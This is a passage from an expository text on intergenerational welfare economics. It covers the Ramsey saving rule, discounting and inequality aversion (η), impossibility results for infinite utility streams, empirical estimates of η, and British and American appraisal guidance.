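The rule tells us how to value a small change to a given path of consumption. Choosing the path is a different problem. Suppose a foundation has 100 units for two equally large groups, one living now and one living later, who have nothing else. Whatever it doesn't spend now is multiplied by R before the later group receives it. Let s be the share it spends now. At the best split, moving a little more to the later group makes no difference, so

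s^(−η) = R × (R × (1 − s))^(−η)

The R in front is there because each unit saved becomes R units. Solving for s gives

s = 1/(1 + R^(1/η − 1))

| η | Spent now if the rest doubles | Later group receives | Spent now if the rest quadruples | Later group receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 133 | 20 | 320 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 59 | 83 | 67 | 133 |

A higher return is a reason to save more, because each saved unit buys more, and a reason to spend more now, because the later group will be richer and need each unit less. With the logarithm, these effects cancel. One more saved unit becomes R units, but each of them counts 1/(R × (1 − s)), so R drops out. When η is below 1, the first effect is larger and a higher return postpones spending, while above 1 the second is larger and spending moves forward. As η grows without limit, the split approaches equal consumption, which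 is 67 for each group if the money doubles.

With the logarithm, only δ can make the split unequal. If the later group lives a century from now and δ is 1 per cent, their welfare counts 0.37 times as much, and the foundation should spend 1/(1 + 0.37) of the money now, or 73 units.

Ramsey studied a community that lives for ever and earns interest on its capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), by Partha Dasgupta, works through a simple version. If capital earns a constant return μ and η is above 1, the best policy saves a constant share of income,

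(μ − δ)/(η × μ)

When δ is 0, this is 1/η, so someone with η = 2 saves half of income whatever the interest rate. This is consistent with the foundation's problem, where the return mattered unless η was 1, because the foundation divides up a stock of money, whereas Ramsey's community divides up income, which rises with the interest rate. With a stock of 100 and η = 2, the community spends 2.5 a year at 5 per cent interest and 5 a year at 10 per cent, so a higher return again brings spending forward.

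### Does the date itself matter?

If anonymity applies to people who live at different dates, giving 4 to Anna now and 9 to Ben in a century is as good as giving 9 to Anna and 4 to Ben, so δ must be 0. A discounted sum is still additive and scale-invariant. It violates only anonymity, because it weights people by when they live, much as Burk's theorem allows a separate weight for each good.

Ramsey wrote in a paper that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He had taken a different view in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing a personal attitude to the future in the talk and a rule for society in the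 paper. The two are compatible, because someone may care less about their own old age without thinking that a government should care less about people born later.

Small discount rates have large effects over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, one life now outweighs 148 equally good lives 500 years from now.

Greaves gives two arguments against a positive δ besides impartiality. One, from Tyler Cowen, uses the Pareto condition. Suppose Sarah could live in this century with a lifetime welfare of 50 or in the next with 55, and nobody else is affected. By the Pareto condition, it is better if she lives later. With δ at 1 per cent a year, her later life adds about 20 to the discounted total, compared with 50 for the earlier one, so discounting ranks the later life lower.

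The other argument concerns the past. If we discount the past at the same rate as the future, so that earlier welfare always counts for more, a death in 1800 was worse than a death today, which seems absurd. If we discount only the future, we can foresee regretting our choices. Suppose a government in 2100 can provide 10 units of welfare to people then or 20 to people in 2200. At 1 per cent, the 20 units count as 7.4, so it chooses the 10. By 2200 neither benefit lies in the future, so its successors count both in full and wish it had chosen the 20. Greaves thinks such regret is arguably less serious than making a plan we know we will later try to undo.

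Anyone who discounts and wants successive generations to agree on a plan has to use a constant δ. Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that if his generation discounted at a higher rate for the first fifty years, it would weigh enjoyments in 2000 against those in 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one.

Impartiality allows us to discount for the chance that later people will never exist. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century, so the expected value of a benefit a century from now is about 90 per cent of its full value. This discounting works only if every option carries the same risk of extinction. If we maximised minus the sum of 1/c, we would favour policies that made extinction more likely, because every added generation lowers the total, just as adding Dora did.

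### Arguments for a positive rate

Kenneth Arrow argued that morality lets us give extra weight to people close to us, including those close in time. According to Greaves, several philosophers and economists reply that we can rank outcomes impartially, counting later welfare equally, and still hold that nobody has to make unlimited sacrifices for the best one. Defenders of discounting can answer that their function is meant to describe advisable policies, with the permitted partiality built in. But then it no longer measures how good an outcome is, which is the task of a social welfare function.

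A more practical argument for discounting is that without it, the present generation must save too much. In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 saves about £300. With a 5 per cent return, the formula for the saving share gives the following results for the values three economists used in their work on climate change.

| Economist | η | δ | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline (1992) | 1.5 | 0 | 67% |
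| William Nordhaus (1994) | 1 | 3% | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 1 | 0.1% | 98% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the last figure outlandish, especially because the model gives the same figure however poor the society is. Greaves adds that this objection is stronger than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give away almost everything, because here the sacrifice benefits people who will be richer than those making it.

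But that is a reason to raise η instead of δ, as some economists mentioned by Greaves conclude. With δ at 0, the saving share is 67 per cent when η is 1.5 and 33 per cent when it is 3. Raising η lowers the weight of later people when they are richer, while raising δ lowers it even if they are poorer. The difference matters when resources run out. In a simple model in which production needs an exhaustible resource, Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal found that consumption eventually falls towards zero if we discount later welfare. Robert Solow found that it can grow indefinitely if we don't. Raising η also gives more priority to the worse off at every date. The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded that we should work out what a pair of values implies in several plausible economies before we settle on it.

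Another argument is that people discount their own future, and a democratic government should respect their preferences. This argument is weakest for long periods, because the people whose welfare the government would discount have no vote.

### An endless future

Suppose humanity never dies out, δ = 0, and consumption starts at 1 and grows at 2 per cent. With η = 2, the sum of −1/c is −1 − 0.98 − 0.96 − … = −51. With η = 1, the sum of the logarithms, 0 + 0.02 + 0.04 + …, grows without limit. In general, the total is finite only if the discount rate δ + ηg is higher than g, so with δ = 0 and positive growth, η must be above 1. We also have to leave out the "−1" in the single formula from the derivation, since it would add the same constant infinitely often.

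When η is above 1, the upper bound on each person's term corresponds to what Ramsey called Bliss, the highest attainable rate of enjoyment. Ramsey measured a path by its total shortfall from Bliss, which can be finite even when total enjoyment is not.

Without growth, the undiscounted totals are infinite for almost any g. We can still compare paths using the overtaking criterion, under which one path is better than another if its running total stays ahead from some date on. By this criterion, 5 for everyone for ever is better than 4 for everyone for ever. But the criterion doesn't guarantee a best option. In an example by David Gale, the generations share a cake that never grows. With a concave g, we can improve any unequal division by making two unequal shares more equal. But an equal division among infinitely many generations gives everyone nothing, which is the worst division.

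Anonymity can also conflict with the Pareto condition when the sequence of generations is endless. Suppose the generations are at levels 4, 9, 4, 9 and so on, and the first generation rises from 4 to 9. The new sequence is better by the Pareto condition. But it still has infinitely many generations at each level, so it is a rearrangement of the old one. If anonymity covers rearrangements of infinitely many people, the two sequences are equally good, which is a contradiction.

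Economists therefore often require only that swaps among finitely many people make no difference. Even this weaker condition conflicts with the others. Peter Diamond published a proof in 1965 that no numerical function is continuous, satisfies the Pareto condition and treats all generations equally. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that no numerical function satisfies the other two conditions even if it can be discontinuous. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no numerical function can represent the overtaking criterion. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that rankings satisfying the Pareto condition and anonymity exist, but no numerical function can represent them.

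Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, weakened the Pareto condition so that a path has to rank higher only if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many generations are better off. They proved that a numerical function can satisfy both this condition and anonymity if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no chain that is endless in both directions, as the integers are. If welfare can only be 1, 2, 3 and so on, such a function exists. If it can be any positive number, none exists, because ..., ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, ... is such a chain. Scale invariance leads to the same chain, since it assumes that we can double or halve any level as often as we like. Rankings that meet both conditions still exist for these levels, but Dubey and Laguzzi show that they are all non-constructive, so nobody can write one down explicitly.

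Later that month, *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2026) showed that there is a function for levels between 0 and 1 that is anonymous even for infinite rearrangements. Its ranking of two paths with the same first generation stays the same if we remove that generation. It also ranks a constant path above the same path with one generation lowered. Geir Asheim and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that no numerical function could have all these properties.

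The function compares two paths using a fixed list of fractions that begins ½, ⅓, ⅔. The path with fewer generations below ½ is better. If the numbers are equal, the path with fewer generations below ⅓ is better, and so on. As an ethical ranking, this has serious faults. If everyone is at 0.6 and we raise one generation to 0.9, the path ranks no higher, because infinitely many generations are still below ⅔. The ranking also depends on the order of the list. Suppose one path has two generations at 0.4, another has one generation at 0.2, and everyone else is at 0.9. The second path is better if the list starts with ½, but worse if it starts with ⅓.

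Requiring a strict preference for reducing inequality creates another conflict, because it is almost always incompatible with representing the ranking by a numerical function, as Alcantud found in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*. Walter Bossert and co-authors did prove in 2007 that some ranking satisfies anonymity, the Pareto condition and the Pigou–Dalton principle, according to Dubey and Laguzzi's *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2021).

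These impossibility results all concern functions that must rank a very wide range of paths. If we rank only the paths for which minus the sum of 1/c is finite, this sum satisfies the Pareto condition, favours equality and stays the same however we reorder the generations. The conflict then remains for paths without enough growth and for η of 1 or less. For those, *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (2026) describes discounting as the typical solution. But as Greaves notes, Dasgupta observed that any positive δ, however small, makes the sums finite, so an endless future is no reason to choose a δ of 1 per cent over a billionth of 1 per cent. And if humanity will eventually die out, the undiscounted sums are finite anyway.

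### Moments and lives

So far we have assumed that each person lives at only one date. Real lives extend over many dates, and we can apply the function either to each moment or to each life as a whole. Suppose Anna and Ben each live for two periods. In one option, Anna's welfare in the two periods is (1, 9) and Ben's is (9, 1). In the other, both have (4, 4).

| What we add up | Lives of (1, 9) and (9, 1) | Two lives of (4, 4) | Better option |
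|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of welfare in each period | 4.39 | 5.55 | (4, 4) |
| Logarithm of each person's lifetime total | 4.61 | 4.16 | (1, 9) and (9, 1) |

If lifetime welfare is the sum of a person's benefits in the two periods, both people have 10 in the first option and 8 in the second. When η is above 0.5, applying the exponent within each period and then summing ranks the first option lower, although both people are better off in it. This violates the Pareto condition for lifetime welfare. The method counts the gap between Anna's bad period and Ben's good one as inequality between people, although their lives are equally good. At η = 0.5 the sum is 8 for both options, and below 0.5 it ranks them in the same order as the lifetime totals.

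The result would be different if the numbers measured consumption. If welfare in each period is the logarithm of consumption, each person's lifetime welfare is 2.20 in the first option and 2.77 in the second, so both are better off with (4, 4). It is right to apply a curved function to each period to turn consumption into welfare, but if what matters is how well people's whole lives go, priority for the worse off should be applied to lifetime welfare. If a life that improves from 1 to 9 is better than one that declines from 9 to 1, lifetime welfare is not a simple sum, and we have to adjust it before we apply η.

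Blackorby and colleagues use lifetime well-being throughout. Ramsey avoided choosing between lifetime and momentary well-being by treating society as if a single person lived at each date. Greaves thinks it is not implausible to apply priority to well-being at each moment. On that view, someone who is suffering now has a strong claim even if the rest of their life is excellent, but supporters of the view have to reject the Pareto condition for lifetime well-being.

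Applying priority to whole lives changes the Ramsey rule. Suppose welfare in each period is consumption to the power 1 − a, with a between 0 and 1, and society applies an inequality aversion of γ to lifetime totals. Within one life, γ does not affect the discount rate, which is δ + ag, because every period belongs to the same total. Between people of the same age who were born at different times, lifetime welfare grows at the rate (1 − a)g, so the discount rate is δ + (a + (1 − a)γ) × g. With a = 0.5, γ = 2, growth of 2 per cent and δ = 0, the discount rate is 1 per cent within a life and 3 per cent between generations.

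If the exponent applies to lifetime welfare, benefits on the same date can have different weights for different people. Suppose an 80-year-old has a lifetime welfare of 50 and a 20-year-old has an expected lifetime welfare of 100. With γ = 1, a unit of welfare given today counts twice as much for the 80-year-old, even if the two are equally well off this year.

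## Estimating the exponent from surveys, taxes and saving

People's own judgements about trade-offs leave a range of values for η. To narrow it, economists have surveyed students, the general public and other economists, and have inferred η from tax schedules, life-satisfaction scores and household saving. Nearly all their estimates concern money, so they can combine the falling value of extra money to a person with priority for the worse off.

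### Leaky buckets

Okun's leaky bucket becomes a survey question if we ask people how much leakage they would accept when a rich person has R times the income of a poor one. Someone who accepts losing at most a share L of a small transfer thinks that a pound for the poor person counts 1/(1 − L) times as much, so

η = −log(1 − L)/log R

If the rich person has twice as much as the poor person, someone who accepts a leak of at most 20 per cent has an η of 0.32. A limit of 50 per cent implies an η of 1, and a limit of 75 per cent implies an η of 2.

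Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, asked several groups of students in Australia and Israel questions of this kind and fitted three forms of social welfare function to the answers. The students' aversion to inequality was much lower than the values economists typically use to measure inequality or design taxes. A function related to the Gini index generally fitted better than the forms with constant inequality aversion, so these students may have cared about gaps between people, which no value of η can express. The low estimates may also reflect a dislike of waste, since every question describes money disappearing.

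Students' answers to hypothetical questions are a weak basis for public policy, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010), in *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, used a representative survey that asked about economic situations the respondents really faced. Each of their measures of inequality aversion predicted people's opinions on other questions, so the answers were not just noise. But the size of the estimate depended "dramatically" on the method. We can use a survey of this kind to rank people by their aversion to inequality, but it is much less reliable for estimating the exponent.

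### Asking the experts

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts on how governments should discount future benefits. An earlier version (2015) covered 197 academics, chosen because they had published on the subject. The researchers asked separately for pure time preference, η, future growth and the risk-free interest rate, rather than only for a discount rate. The median answer for η was 1 and the mean was 1.35.

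More than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable, but this agreement doesn't extend to η. With growth of 2 per cent, one expert can reach a 2 per cent rate with η = 1 and δ = 0, and another with η = 0.5 and δ = 1 per cent. Most of the experts also did not follow the simple Ramsey rule in recommending a rate, so we can't infer their ethical views from their recommendations.

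An expert's choice of η reflects both evidence and moral opinion, and training in economics gives no special authority on moral questions. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues later included philosophers in a survey on discounting between generations, and argued that a more inclusive approach could win support for climate action from several disciplines. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, report the most recent survey, which was part of a review for the British Treasury. Its respondents, a wide range of stakeholders, favoured an η above 1.

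### Income tax and equal sacrifice

Legislators make a judgement about rich and poor whenever they set income tax rates. To extract η from it, economists assume that the legislators wanted everyone to sacrifice the same amount of utility. Suppose someone earns Y, keeps K after tax and pays a marginal rate t, the tax on the last pound earned. If the sacrifice is to stay the same when they earn one more pound, the utility of that pound without tax, Y^(−η), must equal the utility of the part they keep, (1 − t) × K^(−η). Solving for η gives

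η = log(1 − t)/log(K/Y)

For example, a person who earns £40,000, pays £8,000 in tax and has a marginal rate of 28 per cent keeps 80 per cent of their income and 72 per cent of an extra pound, so η is log 0.72/log 0.8 = 1.47. A tax that takes the same share from everyone gives 1, and any tax with a marginal rate above the average rate gives more than 1. The method therefore gives a value below 1 only if the rich pay a smaller share of their income than the poor.

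Ben Groom and David Maddison applied the method to Britain in 2018, along with estimates from saving, insurance and the demand for goods. The four methods gave statistically similar results, with a central estimate of 1.5 and a confidence interval that excluded 1. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) cites the 1.5 estimate as evidence but uses 1. The agreement between methods is some reason to trust the estimate, though less than it seems. The demand method assumes additive preferences, and Deaton had found that British consumers' preferences aren't additive.

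More fundamentally, the tax method estimates the exponent of a social welfare function by assuming that lawmakers aimed for equal sacrifice. A government that maximised a sum of utilities with η above 0 would not do so. If taxes did not affect how much people earn, it would tax the richest down to a common level before taxing anyone else. Real tax schedules also depend on lobbying, elections and fears that people will work less.

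*The marginal social valuation of income for the UK* infers η from two other kinds of policy, foreign aid and proposed fines that rise with income. A fine of one week's income reduces everyone's utility by the same amount if η is 1. If η is 2, it reduces the utility of the poor more, and an equal sacrifice would require a larger share of income from the rich. The paper reports values close to 1 from these policies and from a modified version of the tax method, but also reports that the results are sensitive to the approach.

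### Life satisfaction

In 2008, Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated η from how reported happiness changes with income, which requires no assumption about lawmakers. They used six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. For each survey, they found the η at which the formula for g, applied to income, best predicted people's answers. The estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. At 1.26, each doubling of income raises happiness by about a sixth less than the previous doubling.

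The six surveys agree closely, but the method measures only how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises, not how much priority the worse off deserve. It also assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on the questionnaire is as large a change in welfare as a step from 8 to 9. If satisfaction scores rose with the logarithm of income, but each further step on the scale stood for a larger change in welfare, η would be below 1. The researchers tested for such distortion and found that allowing for it lowered their estimate only slightly, to 1.24.

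### Saving and insurance

A household that plans its spending over several years follows its own version of the Ramsey rule. When the interest rate rises by 1 percentage point, it saves more now, and its annual consumption growth rises by 1/η percentage points. The increase is 1 point if η = 1 and 0.4 points if η = 2.5.

In 2015 the economist Tomas Havranek collected 2,735 estimates, from 169 published studies, of how strongly consumption growth responds to interest rates. η is 1 divided by this response. Researchers had too often left out negative or statistically insignificant results, which pushed the average response up. After correcting for this, Havranek put the response at 0.3 to 0.4 for households that own assets, which implies an η between 2.5 and 3.3. In studies that used national totals, the corrected response was about zero, which would make η infinite. This is weak evidence that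 only the worst-off person counts, because small errors in a small response make large errors in η.

The premiums people pay for insurance provide another estimate of η, because they indicate how averse people are to risk. Suppose a household that consumes 100 has a 1 per cent chance of losing 50. The expected loss is 0.5, but a household with η = 1 would pay up to 0.69 to avoid the risk, and one with η = 2 would pay up to 0.99.

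### What private choices can tell us about ethics

When Anna buys insurance, she decides about her own money in good and bad years. She may be cautious and care nothing about Ben, or she may gamble for fun and still vote for high taxes on the rich. Her saving is no better as evidence of her ethics, because it reflects impatience, habit, provision for children and whether a bank will lend to her. Someone who cannot borrow may be unable to respond to a change in interest rates, and a researcher who overlooks this will mistake the borrowing limit for a high η.

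Private choices are still worth looking at, because someone who accepts the plain sum of welfare needs to know only the curvature of the function that turns money into welfare. That curvature is a matter of fact, and how people treat their own money is evidence about it, if Sen's doubt about whether such choices measure welfare can be answered. Many economists use distributional weights to make this conversion from money to welfare. *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, a meta-analysis by Acland and Greenberg, describes the weights as a correction for the diminishing marginal utility of income.

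The other reason is that a civil servant who picks η by introspection imposes a personal ethical view on the public, whereas an estimate from behaviour at least reflects the public's own choices. This argument is stronger for a road that will serve the people whose savings the researchers studied than for a transfer between strangers.

Giving extra priority to people with lower welfare requires a further judgement, which none of this evidence supplies. Because Layard's estimate is above 1, it also requires first choosing a zero point for welfare.

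### Inequality between people and between dates

In *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, Venmans and Groom (2021) tested whether people apply the same η to contemporaries as to people living at different dates. They used hypothetical choices between projects that affected air pollution, recreational forest or soil fertility, with inequality either between regions or between dates.

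The average η was 2.9 between regions. Between dates, it was 2.0 when environmental quality was getting worse and 1.4 when it was improving. If one group has half the environmental quality of another, a small improvement for the worse-off group therefore counts 7.5 times as much as the same improvement for the better-off group when both live now, 4 times as much when the worse-off group lives later, and 2.6 times as much when it lives earlier. Respondents were also more averse to inequality when the projects involved losses rather than gains. η differed less between air, forest and soil.

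Venmans and Groom conclude that their results reject a single Ramsey rule, because one exponent doesn't fit both kinds of inequality for the average respondent. The study concerns environmental quality, so the figures may not carry over to income, and hypothetical questions have the same weakness here as in the leaky-bucket surveys. People may also give more weight to gaps they can see than to gaps between generations that never meet. The survey can't show whether that is a moral conviction or a failure of imagination, as Ramsey said of discounting. Someone who thinks it is a failure can keep one exponent and treat the responses as mistakes.

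The last column below gives the weight of a small gain to one person relative to the same gain to someone with twice as much.

| Evidence | η | Weight at half the level |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on discounting, median (Drupp and colleagues) | 1 | 2 |
| Life satisfaction (Layard and co-authors) | 1.26 | 2.4 |
| Tax, saving, demand and insurance in Britain (Groom and Maddison) | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Environment, between dates, improving (Venmans and Groom) | 1.4 | 2.6 |
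| Environment, between dates, declining (Venmans and Groom) | 2.0 | 4 |
| Environment, between regions (Venmans and Groom) | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Saving by households with assets (Havranek) | 2.5 to 3.3 | 5.7 to 10 |

Averaging these rows would make no sense, because they measure different things. If the exponent is meant to capture only how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, the happiness data are the most direct evidence, and they suggest a value a little above 1.

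### British guidance

The February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, the British government's manual for assessing public spending, contained two different values of η. The value for distributional weights was 1.3. To calculate a group's weight, *The Green Book* divided the national median income by the group's median income, after adjusting both for household size, and raised the result to the power 1.3. A pound for a group at half the national median therefore counted as £2.46, and a pound for a group at twice the median as 41 pence. Officials who used the weights had to show unweighted figures beside the weighted ones.

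For discounting, η was 1. With growth of 2 per cent, pure time preference of 0.5 per cent and another 1 per cent for catastrophic risk, the Ramsey rule gave a discount rate of 3.5 per cent. This η was inconsistent with the one used to weight people alive today, because it reduced the weight on a richer person by less. After 30 years of 2 per cent growth, the average person is 1.81 times as rich as today, and with η = 1 an extra pound for them counts 0.55 times as much, before any allowance for time preference or risk. An extra pound for a contemporary who is already 1.81 times as rich as the median had a weight of 0.46.

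The guidance discounted health effects at only 1.5 per cent because it left out the growth term. Unlike an extra pound, an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer, so η for income does not enter the calculation.

Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes, from a plausible British range of 1 to 1.5. They also lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent, kept pure time preference at 0.5 per cent, and subtracted 0.5 points for the possibility of rare economic disasters. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 per cent. They rounded this to 2 per cent after comparing it with bond yields, their survey and foreign guidelines, then added 1 point for the risk of a typical project. The recommended rate therefore fell to 3 per cent even though η went up.

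The Treasury announced a cut in the discount rate in September 2026 as part of its plans to boost investment, Reuters reported. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new rate of 3 per cent in the Budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026). HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October to reflect the changes. Because the 3 per cent rate is rounded, it is compatible with more than one exponent and doesn't by itself imply an η of 1.25. Before the allowance for project risk, the review's other figures give 1.5 per cent with η = 1 and 2.25 per cent with η = 1.5. The review also proposed changing the exponent for weights, so appraisals should take both values from the October text and not from older summaries.

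### American guidance

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The November 2023 version allowed agencies to weight benefits by income with an exponent of 1.4, which makes a dollar at half the median income count as $2.64. Critics objected that such weights would divert benefit–cost analysis from its role as a test of efficiency.

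The 2023 version set the discount rate at 2 per cent, falling to 1.1 per cent for effects in the distant future, as the National Law Review reported. The 2 per cent rate came mainly from government bond yields rather than a chosen η. American agencies therefore had an explicit exponent for inequality between people but not between dates.

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes the executive order in which President Trump directed OMB to do so and to restore the 2003 version. In April, OMB's director also rescinded the revised companion circular on federal programmes and restored its 1992 text, in Vought (2025), *Rescission and Reinstatement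 of Circular No. A-94*.

The 2003 circular calls for agencies to describe who gains and who loses but provides no weights, so a dollar counts equally for rich and poor, as it does when η is 0. It uses discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, taken from the returns to consumers and to private investment. With 2 per cent growth and no pure time preference, the Ramsey rule gives these rates when η is 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. Nobody chose the rates on those grounds, but the circular's method ignores inequality among people alive now while discounting benefits to later people as steeply as a strong egalitarian would if those people were going to be richer.

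### Reporting results over a range

The evidence leaves η uncertain and the choice is partly ethical, so a single weighted total hides a judgement that readers may not share. Suppose one project gives £10 million to households at half the median income, and another gives £55 million to households at twice the median. The table shows the benefits in millions of pounds, weighted relative to the median.

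| η | £10 million at half the median | £55 million at twice the median | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 55 | Second |
| 1 | 20 | 27.5 | Second |
| 1.25 | 23.8 | 23.1 | First |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 19.4 | First |
| 3 | 80 | 6.9 | First |

Instead of leaving readers to guess where the change occurs, we can calculate it. When each option benefits one group, the η at which they are equally good is

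η = log(ratio of the benefits)/log(ratio of the incomes)

Here the break-even η is log 5.5/log 4 = 1.23. The Green Book calls this a switching value, and the February edition asked officials to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option. A switching value of 0.3 or 4 would mean that almost any defensible η gives the same answer. But 1.23 is inside the range that the British evidence supports, so the choice depends on η, and the report should say so. Like the Ramsey rule, the formula works only for small benefits.

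With more than two groups, the ranking can change twice as the exponent rises, as it did for (1, 6, 6) and (1.1, 2, 12). We should therefore also calculate the totals at several exponents, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3. The list includes values below 1 because leaky-bucket answers suggest them, and values up to 3 because saving and the environmental choices do.

The switching value should be recalculated when benefits arrive at different dates. Suppose the first project's £10 million arrives only after 50 years of 1.5 per cent growth, when the same households have 2.1 times their present income. With δ at 0, the switching value rises from 1.23 to 2.66, because the beneficiaries will no longer be poor by today's standards. An analyst with a single η of 1.4 would therefore choose the second project. With the two exponents from the environmental study, 2.9 between people and 1.4 between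 dates, the first project is chosen. Its benefit is multiplied by 4^2.9 = 56 because the recipients are poorer and by 0.35 because of the delay, for a combined weight of about 20, well above the 5.5 needed. An analyst who uses one exponent should say that this is a choice and show what happens if the two differ. Pure time preference should be varied separately, because changing δ and η together would not show which of them matters.

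Freeman and Groom disagree with part of this advice. They would drop sensitivity tests on the discount rate, because they think a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, they would publish the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A fixed rate stops departments from picking whichever rate favours their own project, and it suits a government that has made its ethical choice and has to apply it to thousands of decisions. A researcher advising the public has no such mandate, and can give the official figure first and then the switching value.
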